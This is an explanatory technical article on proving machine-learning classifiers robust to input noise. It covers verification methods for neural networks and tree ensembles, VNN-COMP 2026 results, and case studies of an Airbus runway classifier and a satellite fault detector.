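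An adversarially trained MNIST classifier was an exception to this pattern. It resisted small worst-case disturbances but handled random noise worse than an ordinary classifier, with 78.2% accuracy against 96.9% at σ = 0.3. Its decision boundary is far from flat, and it appears to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes but not large ones.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, approached the question from the other side, by asking how often random noise reveals a nearby worst-case error. For noise spread evenly over a ball of radius r around the input, and a flat boundary at distance d, they proved:

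Pr(flip) ≤ ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

In one test on ImageNet, an attack against a standard network succeeded on 94.2% of the images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random disturbances on images where the attack had succeeded, each up to 10 times as large as the successful attack. These disturbances changed the network's label for only 2.5% of the images.

The same test on CIFAR-10 shows the limits of the flat model. With n = 3,072 and r = 10d, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per disturbance, so 2,000 disturbances should affect at most 0.02% of the images. They affected about 41%. Either the boundary bends towards these images or the attack missed closer errors. A moderate error in the distance would explain the result, since the formula predicts that more than half of the images would be affected if the boundary were 40% closer. The flat model can estimate distances fairly well and still be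 wrong about rare failures by a factor of thousands.

### When does a worst-case proof cover random noise?

A worst-case proof covers random noise only if the noise stays within the margin. This is easy to guarantee when the noise has a small maximum size. For example, rounding a reading to the nearest multiple of a step Δ causes an error of at most Δ/2, so a proof for a box with half-width Δ/2 covers every rounding error.

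Gaussian noise has no maximum. A single value falls outside ±4σ with probability 2Φ(−4), or about 0.0000633. Among the 150,528 values of the colour image, 9.5 do so on average. The probability that none does is:

(1 − 0.0000633)^150,528 ≈ e^(−9.5) ≈ 0.00007

A proof for a box of ±4σ covers only about 7 in 100,000 noisy images, though the classifier may well label the others correctly.

For a box of ±kσ to hold 99.9% of the noisy images, k must satisfy:

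(1 − 2Φ(−k))^150,528 = 0.999

This means that 2Φ(−k) is about 0.001/150,528, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁹, which gives k ≈ 5.8. The same calculation for smaller inputs gives:

| Number of features | Noisy inputs entirely within ±4σ | Half-width of a box that holds 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (collision study) | 99.96% | 3.8σ |
| 784 (MNIST) | 95% | 4.8σ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 82% | 5.1σ |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) | 0.007% | 5.8σ |

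A proof for the 5.8σ box must cover its corners, which lie 5.8 × 388, or about 2,250σ, from the centre. If all weights are equally large, a flat boundary must be at least that far away for the proof to succeed. A distance of 3.09σ is enough to keep the flip rate at 0.1%, so the proof requires over 700 times the necessary distance. If the boundary depends on a single feature, the box proof requires just 5.8σ, less than twice the necessary distance. An L2 ball fits Gaussian noise better than a box, but it still needs a radius of about 390σ to hold 99.9% of the noisy images.

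Pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, so camera noise has a maximum size. But changing each pixel by up to that amount could turn any image into any other.

### Noise that depends on brightness or neighbouring pixels

The calculations so far assume that errors have the same σ at every pixel and are independent between pixels. Real sensors often violate both assumptions. The random arrival of light produces shot noise, whose variance grows with brightness. Other errors, such as flicker in a camera's exposure, affect many pixels together.

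For Gaussian noise of any such kind, the flip probability at a flat boundary becomes Φ(−d/σᵤ), where σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the boundary:

σᵤ² = uᵀΣu

Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each value and how each pair of values varies together. If the errors are independent but unequal, the formula reduces to σᵤ² = u₁²σ₁² + … + uₙ²σₙ². Shot noise therefore affects a classifier that relies on bright pixels more than one that relies on dark pixels.

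Correlation between the errors in different values can matter far more. In the colour image with d = 2.33σ, independent noise flips the label 1% of the time. If flicker instead adds the same random amount to every value, again with standard deviation σ, each pixel is as noisy as before, but the effect depends on the classifier's weights. If all the weights are equal, the errors add up, σᵤ rises to 388σ, and the label flips almost 50% of the time. If the weights sum to zero, as in a classifier that compares the left half of the image with the right, the errors cancel and the label never changes.

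Franceschi and colleagues added noise to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images, with a variance proportional to brightness and the same total noise for every image. Their theory predicted that the noise needed to flip the label 15% of the time would be between ½√n and 2√n times as large as the smallest worst-case disturbance. Most results fell roughly in this range, but images with many white pixels sometimes exceeded it. The theory assumes that the direction of the decision boundary is random relative to the noise, and the researchers suggested that this assumption fails because white pixels often belong to the background.

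A box proof is less sensitive to such details. Each Gaussian value falls outside a box of ±5.8σ with probability 6.6 × 10⁻⁹. The probability that at least one of the 150,528 values does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, 0.1%, however the errors are correlated. If the noise depends on brightness, each pixel can have its own margin of 5.8σᵢ.

### Which property matters for safety?

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. Engineers commonly judge safety-critical systems by failure rates, such as failures per hour or per demand, and accept a rate below some threshold. They can use a flip probability to help calculate such a rate, but they can't infer from the existence of a counterexample how often it will occur.

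Mangal and colleagues consider worst-case requirements too strong when there is no attacker, and a flat decision boundary illustrates why. If the boundary lies at L2 distance d from the 224 × 224 image, the classifier fails every worst-case requirement with a margin larger than d. Yet Gaussian noise with a typical length of 10d would flip the label with a probability of about 10⁻³²⁹. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, showed how much this strictness can shrink certified regions on MNIST networks. At the same permitted failure rate, their purely probabilistic method certified noise regions 7 to 44 times as wide as those from an earlier method that started from worst-case bounds.

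The choice between random and worst-case noise also affects training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that worst-case robustness lowers ordinary accuracy and can require arbitrarily large amounts of data, while for some problems probabilistic robustness has almost none of these drawbacks. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on disturbed images but give the most extreme ones less weight, so that rare worst cases do not dominate. This weighting is sensible for natural noise but is a weakness if an attacker chooses the disturbance.

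One argument for worst-case proofs is that a probabilistic claim has to assume a noise distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' PRBench benchmark, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept its correct labels 62% of the time under uniform noise but 44% of the time under Gaussian noise, both at a noise setting of 0.1. A worst-case proof stays valid if the distribution changes, for example because a sensor ages, as long as the noise remains within the margin.

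Sutton and colleagues add that good results under random noise can hide weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The same PRBench network kept 98% of its correct labels under uniform noise at a setting of 0.03, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the strongest attacks. However, Ford and colleagues point out that a classifier that makes errors under random noise is also not secure against an attacker.

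A worst-case proof can also be used to bound the risk from random noise. If a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout a box around an input, the probability that noise flips the label is at most the probability that it pushes the input outside the box. Bounding that probability requires knowing how often each sensor makes a large error, but not how the errors are correlated. The necessary box is usually too large for the proof to succeed on images, but it can be realistic for a few sensor readings. If the margin of 0.05 in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's six-feature collision study is the half-width of the box, a proof at an input covers 99.9% of Gaussian errors with σ up to about 0.013, or half that if 0.05 is the full width.

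## How is a neural network proved robust?

Local robustness comes down to whether one number is positive. Let K be the class that the network reports for the original input, and let f(x)ⱼ be its score for class j at a noisy input x. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, define the gap at x as:

F(x) = f(x)_K − max f(x)ⱼ, where the maximum covers every class j other than K

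The gap is positive where K still has the highest score, and zero or negative where another class ties with K or beats it. The network is therefore robust if the smallest gap in the noise box is greater than zero.

Verifiers usually bound the smallest gap from above and below. An attack such as PGD searches the box for an input with a small gap. If it finds one with a gap at or below zero, that input is a counterexample. A bounding method calculates a number that the gap cannot fall below anywhere in the box. If this lower bound is positive, the network is robust. If the attack finds only positive gaps and the lower bound is negative, robustness is neither proved nor disproved, and the verifier needs a tighter bound.

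### Intervals and linear bounds

Take two tiny networks with a single input x between −1 and 1. Their gaps are:

- G₁ = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- G₂ = 0.4 − ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(2x)

Both networks are robust. G₁ equals 1.5 − |x|, which is never below 0.5. G₂ is always 0.4, because ReLU(2x) is twice ReLU(x). This kind of algebra is impractical for a network with thousands of units, so verifiers use methods that work on any network.

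Interval bound propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. In G₁, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This is inconclusive because, as in the earlier example of x − x, the calculation doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x. For G₂, the same method gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 1 + 0 = −0.6.

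Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the value z entering a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1.

For G₁, the upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Substituting them gives:

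G₁ ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, can prove that a deep network is robust around a given input. It starts with the gap between the correct class's score and another class's score, replaces each ReLU with a line that bounds it from above or below, and works backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear lower bound on the gap, and its smallest value is easy to calculate because it lies at a corner of the box of allowed inputs. If that value is positive for every other class, no noise within the box can change the classification.

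G₂ needs an upper line for ReLU(x) and a lower line for ReLU(2x):

G₂ ≥ 0.4 − (x + 1)/2 + αx = −0.1 + (α − ½)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.6, no better than the interval result. The best choice, α = ½, gives −0.1, which still doesn't prove robustness. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to raise the bound. No choice of slope is enough here, because the calculation bounds the two ReLUs separately and ignores that they switch on at the same point.

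### Splitting into cases

Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it. For x ≥ 0, the ReLUs equal x and 2x, so G₂ = 0.4 − x + x = 0.4. For x ≤ 0, both are zero and G₂ is again 0.4. The two cases cover every input, so the network is robust.

| Lower bound from | G₁ | G₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Best linear bounds | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Linear bounds after a split at x = 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
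| True smallest gap | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A branch-and-bound verifier calculates a lower bound for the whole box, and if the bound is not positive, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

One way to split is to cut the noise box into smaller boxes. Even intervals can prove G₂ this way. On a piece of width h with x ≥ 0, they give a bound of 0.4 − h, so three pieces of width ⅓ suffice for the positive half, and one more suffices for the negative half. But cutting the range of every input into three gives 3ⁿ pieces for n inputs, which is far too many for images. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on individual ReLUs, with one case for the unit being on and one for it being off. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the box is called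 stable and needs no split, so the difficulty of a proof depends heavily on how many units are unstable.

Charon, a tool by Anderson and colleagues, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property by bounding the network's outputs. If that also fails, it splits the input region in two and repeats both steps on each part. A policy learned from earlier verification problems decides where to split and how precise a bound to use. On hundreds of properties of image networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, an interval-based tool, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, an exact solver.

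Their paper also gives an example of splitting on a unit. The tool encloses a layer's possible values in a zonotope, a many-sided shape that is symmetric about its centre. For a network with two inputs, a single zonotope contains a point where both classes score 1.2, so the proof fails, although the correct class's true score is always at least 0.1 higher than the other's. If the tool keeps one zonotope for the case where a ReLU is on and another for the case where it is off, neither contains a point where the classes tie, and the proof succeeds.

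### Exact encodings

A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) minimises a linear expression in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode y = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, it uses a switch variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force y = z when a = 1, so the unit is on, and y = 0 when a = 0, so it is off. Minimising the gap under these constraints gives its exact minimum. The solver usually begins by letting a take fractional values, which for G₂ gives −0.1, the same as the best linear bounds. It then fixes a to 0 and to 1 in turn, so it too works by branch and bound.

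Another approach is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical reasoning about cases with a solver for linear constraints. The best-known early example is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It searches the box for an input with a gap of zero or less, and at first it allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input determines. For G₂, a first attempt might be x = 0, with the output of ReLU(x) set to 1 and the output of ReLU(2x) set to 0. The gap would then be −0.6, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1. Reluplex tries to correct such mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated corrections fail. In G₂, neither case has a solution, so no counterexample exists.

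Both encodings are complete in principle, but the number of cases can double with each unstable ReLU, so 50 unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases.

### Why the exact problem is hard

This growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because the exact problem is NP-hard. This can be shown using 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this efficiently for all formulas.

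Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a robustness problem. Give the network one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true, and let its gap be the sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each clause, a ReLU that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or not b or c", this is ReLU(b − a − c).
- For each variable v, the term ReLU(v) − 2ReLU(v − ½), which is 0 at v = 0 and v = 1 and positive in between.

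The gap is never negative, and it reaches zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The box with centre ½ and half-width ½ therefore contains a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, uses a similar construction to test whether tools give correct answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks built from formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the hardest problems of a given size, because many individual problems are much easier.

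### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs easier by using certified training, which lowers an upper bound on the network's error over the whole box, whereas adversarial training lowers the error only on the inputs that an attack finds. The bound is often calculated by interval bound propagation, and training on it pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow.

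Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that a network that resists attacks can still be hard to verify. They gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image, and it could not prove any of their adversarially trained networks robust on any of the first 10 images. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a second network of the same design to match, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the adversarially trained network gives for the clean images. A second term in the training objective penalises wide intervals.

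The results for CIFAR-10, with a margin of 2/255 (two grey levels), were:

| Training method | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Intervals only | 67.49% | Not given | 55.99% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The last column shows certified robustness, counting only images the network classifies correctly. AD-CERT makes proofs possible for most images but lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 9 percentage points. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy falls by almost 20 points, and certified robustness is only 35.84%.

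The weight of the interval term is a compromise between ordinary accuracy and certified robustness. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues found that lowering the weight steadily improved ordinary accuracy, while certified robustness improved at first and then fell sharply. Surprisingly, training with tighter linear bounds usually works worse than training with loose intervals. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and so harder to optimise.

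Which training method is best also depends on how much the developer values ordinary accuracy relative to guarantees. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares each method across many settings instead of at a single chosen one. Plain interval training was among the best methods when ordinary accuracy mattered most, while MTL-IBP and SABR, which combine intervals with attacks, were best when guarantees mattered most.

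Certified robustness depends on the verifier as well as the network. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks with MTL-IBP and checked each on 10,000 test images, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier proved one CIFAR-10 network robust on 66.04% of the images at 2/255, slightly above the result for AD-CERT. It proved a wider version robust on 60.28% but timed out on another 14.33%. The wider network could therefore be robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of the images, and may be the more robust network.

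### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 took place in July in Lisbon. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, but loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others are scaled accordingly, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,000.

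On a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification tasks, the tool nnenum solved 841 but scored only 2.9 out of 100, because the organisers penalised it for 54 other answers that they counted as incorrect.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Many concern the local robustness of image classifiers, but others cover malware detection, power grids, database software and controllers for vehicles and aircraft. The top three tools were:

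| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The β stands for a technique that builds the conditions of each split, such as "this unit is on", into the linear bounds. It also solved all 245 instances in a second track of less popular benchmarks. The tool had already won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, listed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

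Vibecheck was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It uses most of the techniques described above, including intervals, zonotopes, tuned linear bounds, MIP and branch and bound. In the main track, the organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect and none of Vibecheck's. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, relies mainly on zonotopes. It splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

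A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if they fail. This was enough for 46% of the instances. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, it proved 54 properties, while the top three tools each proved 139.

The share of instances solved varies greatly between benchmarks:

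| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
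| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Verifying small networks has become much faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per property, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance. Some of these instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable. The transformers are tiny by current standards, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

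The designers select the instances, so none of these percentages is a typical success rate. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they removed images for which basic linear bounds could already prove robustness. For the transformers, they also removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can hardly expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other tool, but this result deserves caution because 10 of its answers on other benchmarks were counted as incorrect. The sentence benchmark, however, inflates the overall share of solved instances, because it supplies almost a third of them and uses networks with only 128 hidden units.

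The hardest cases came from the networks that Kaulen had trained to be verifiable. He chose 60 instances that ranged from easy to unsolved, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, so faster verifiers are still needed even with better training.

### Checking an Airbus classifier for runway objects

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) applies verification to a prototype Airbus classifier meant to help pilots by recognising objects while an aircraft taxis. Its images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. Each image is reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels and shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this version in a product.

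The researchers checked the correctly labelled images for three disturbances, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε.
- Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey value μ by the same factor c.

Verifiers normally take a separate range for each input, which describes noise but not changes in brightness or contrast. An extra layer in front of the network can represent these changes. For brightness, the layer calculates each pixel as xᵢ + b, so the verifier can treat b as an additional input. If the xᵢ can vary as well, the layer covers noise and brightness together. For contrast, the layer calculates each pixel as μ + c(xᵢ − μ), with c as the only input. Adding noise here would multiply one unknown by another, which these verifiers cannot handle directly.

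In one study, researchers used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and tried many sizes of disturbance for each image. A counterexample at one size is also a counterexample at every larger size, and a proof at one size covers every smaller one. This let them infer about 60% of the answers without running the verifier. They still needed more than 17,000 runs, each with a limit of 22,500 seconds (just over six hours).

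| Largest disturbance | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The contrast results cover all 1,145 images. The others cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

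Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce some camera noise, while light and weather are hard to predict. But the comparison is uneven, because brightness and contrast each vary a single number, whereas noise varies 1,024 pixels independently. A noise box of size 0.05 includes every brightness shift of up to 0.05. The noise results also concern the worst pattern in the box, which random camera noise may hardly ever produce.

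The extra freedom also explains the undecided cases. Marabou settled almost every brightness and contrast question, but it did not decide almost half of the images at a noise level of 0.05 (about 13 of 255 grey levels).

### Checking a fault detector for satellites

Satellites turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy spinning wheels, and a broken wheel can end a mission. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that looks for early signs of failure in measurements of a wheel's speed and friction. The program distinguishes four types of anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Ordinary code first estimates the friction and summarises its sudden changes in two histograms. Two neural networks, each with only 10 hidden ReLUs, then use the histograms to detect anomalies C and D. Simple thresholds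 detect A and B.

Marabou can give a definite answer for networks this small. But the disturbances affect the raw measurements, which code converts into histograms before passing them to the networks. The researchers knew of no tool that could calculate every histogram a given disturbance might produce.

They therefore estimated the range of each histogram bar by making 10 disturbed copies of each series of measurements, calculating the copies' histograms, and recording each bar's lowest and highest value. Marabou then checked every histogram within these limits. It ran one query for each of the three wrong classes, and if none had a solution, the network was robust throughout the range.

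The proof covers every histogram in this range, but the range can miss some that the disturbance would produce and include others that it never would. If the height of a bar varied continuously and at random, an eleventh copy would have a 2/11 (18%) chance of falling outside the limits set by the first ten. Longuet and colleagues report that the limits changed little beyond 10 copies. This sampling evidence supports their choice but does not prove that the range covers every disturbed measurement.

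The tests covered several kinds of random noise, a slowly drifting sensor, missing data and scaling of the whole signal. At similar noise power, the networks withstood uniform noise much better than Gaussian or Poisson noise. Scaling the signal by more than 2% often changed the class they assigned. However, many of these changes affected only the urgency level, and the networks were considerably more robust when judged only on whether they still detected the anomaly.

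The researchers also proved a result that does not depend on the 10 copies. For anomaly C, they looked for simple conditions on a histogram that guarantee which class the network reports. For example, the network reports the lowest urgency level, C1, for every histogram that stays within the limits seen for C1 and has a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83. The weighted sum is the total of each bar's height multiplied by its position. These conditions exclude 11% of the C1 histograms in the data. The researchers found similar conditions for "no C" and for the highest urgency level, but none for the middle level or for any class of anomaly D. A program could check the conditions on each new histogram during operation. Whenever they hold, the network's answer is guaranteed without any assumption about the noise.

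## How is a tree ensemble proved robust?

A decision tree that tests one feature at a time is easier to verify than a neural network, because the inputs that reach each leaf form a box and all get the same output. A verifier can check these boxes exactly, one by one. Verification becomes difficult when many trees are combined.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an exact method for a single tree whose running time is proportional to the tree's size. For each leaf, the method calculates how far each feature would have to move for the input to enter that leaf's box. The largest of these movements is the L∞ distance to the leaf. The smallest distance to any leaf with a different class is the smallest disturbance that changes the tree's answer.

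### Combining the trees

An ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, so a verifier has to know which leaves a single input can reach at the same time. Suppose three small trees judge the collision example, and the ensemble reports "clear" if their total is positive:

| Tree | Test | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance ≤ 0.58 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | distance ≤ 0.62 | 2 | −1 |
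| 3 | speed ≤ 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At a distance of 0.60 and a speed of 0.48, the total is 4.5, so the answer is "clear". With ε = 0.05, the noise box covers distances from 0.55 to 0.65 and speeds from 0.43 to 0.53.

VoTE, the tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built, checks such a box as follows:

1. It starts with the whole box and a total of zero.
2. It splits the box according to the tests in the first tree and adds the output of each leaf to the total for that piece.
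3. It passes each piece to the next tree and repeats the process. If a piece contains no inputs, VoTE discards that combination of leaves.
4. After the last tree, it checks the total for each remaining piece. If one violates the property, VoTE stops and returns that piece as a counterexample.

The three trees have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of leaves. Trees 1 and 2 cannot both output −1, because the distance would have to be at most 0.58 and also above 0.62. This rules out two combinations. The lowest total among the other six is 0.5, so the ensemble is robust at this input. If Tree 3 output −1.5 instead of −0.5, a distance of 0.57 and a speed of 0.52 would be a counterexample, with a total of −0.5.

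An ensemble of B trees with depth d has up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves. For 25 trees of depth 20, this is 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. VoTE depends on most of these combinations being impossible, which is more likely when the trees test the same few features. It also explores the smaller piece of each split first, to find the empty pieces sooner. This made verifying random forests 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast in the collision study and 4.2 to 11.2 times as fast on digits, compared with always taking the left or the right branch first.

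The verifier must also reproduce the rounding errors of the program it checks. Adding up the trees' outputs and then dividing by the number of trees can give a slightly different result from dividing each output first. VoTE therefore uses the same 32-bit numbers and order of operations as the libraries that trained the models.

### A fast bound

VoTE has a second method that ignores the combinations. It adds up the trees' lowest outputs to get a lower bound on the total, and their highest outputs to get an upper bound. It looks at each leaf only once, so 25 trees of depth 20 need at most about 26 million steps. The bounds are sound but not complete. In the example, the lower bound is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, which doesn't prove robustness because it includes the impossible case in which Trees 1 and 2 both output −1.

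Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used this method to check that predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1. All their random forests passed within a fraction of a second. For gradient boosting machines, which train each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, the bound was too loose to prove this. The exact method took up to 8,750 seconds on the collision models and was impractical on the digit models.

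Their soundness proof has a gap when the ensemble uses softmax. The proof assumes that raising the scores never lowers any output. This is true of averaging, but with softmax, raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose two classes' scores can each lie between 0 and 2. Applying softmax to both lower limits or both upper limits gives 0.5 for each class, but scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88 and 0.12. A robustness check can avoid this by comparing the scores before softmax, because softmax doesn't change their ranking.

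### The collision study of 2019

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained their collision models on 30,000 simulated encounters between two vehicles on curved paths and checked them on the 3,000 test inputs with ε = 0.05. To see whether noisy training data would help, they added 25 copies of each training example, with random noise of up to ε in each feature, and trained the models again. The table shows the results for ensembles of 25 trees before and after this change:

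| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Verification time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, depth 10 | 90.0% → 89.1% | 50.3% → 60.0% | 286 → 904 |
| Random forest, depth 15 | 92.9% → 92.2% | 35.1% → 42.4% | 1,651 → 12,833 |
| Random forest, depth 20 | 94.5% → 93.7% | 29.6% → 32.7% | 2,520 → 53,387 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 5 | 93.8% → 93.1% | 40.4% → 46.2% | 2 → 4 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 10 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 34.0% → 34.2% | 69 → 142 |
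| Gradient boosting, depth 15 | 96.0% → 94.8% | 33.8% → 32.5% | 511 → 1,642 |

Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. They cut the domain into smaller boxes, so a noise box is more likely to overlap one with a different class. The boosted model of depth 5 was almost as accurate as the forest of depth 20 and considerably more robust. VoTE also verified it over 1,000 times faster than the forest.

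Training on noisy data improved the robustness of shallow forests most. The largest gain was 10.5 percentage points, for a forest of 20 trees with depth 10. Both boosted models of depth 15 became slightly less robust. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, but verifying the largest forest took almost 15 hours instead of 42 minutes. Verification probably slowed because many branches in the original forests stopped before the maximum depth, while the noisy data produced fuller trees with more combinations to check.

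Even a perfect classifier changes its answer near the boundary between collisions and near misses, so 100% robustness may be unattainable and 30% may be less alarming than it sounds. The study does not estimate how many test inputs lie that close to the boundary.

### Digits and the limits of enumeration

The MNIST digits were much harder because trees that choose among 784 pixels share few features, so most combinations of their leaves remain possible. After 72 hours, VoTE had not finished listing every region of an ensemble with just five trees of depth 10.

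To make robustness checks feasible, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let the noise change only the pixels in a 5 × 5 window, by one grey level, and moved the window across the image. A forest of 25 trees with depth 20 was 96.4% accurate and 83.7% robust, and took 1,552 seconds to check. A boosted model of 100 trees with depth 10 was 96.3% accurate and 78.8% robust, and took 486 seconds. Larger models were generally more robust here, unlike in the collision study. The noise never affected more than 25 pixels at once, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to noise across the whole image.

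### Bounding first, splitting only when necessary

The times above soon became outdated. Later in 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* combined the fast bound with the exact method. Like the branch-and-bound verifiers for neural networks, VoTE now bounds the total for a box first and splits the box according to the next tree only if the bound is inconclusive.

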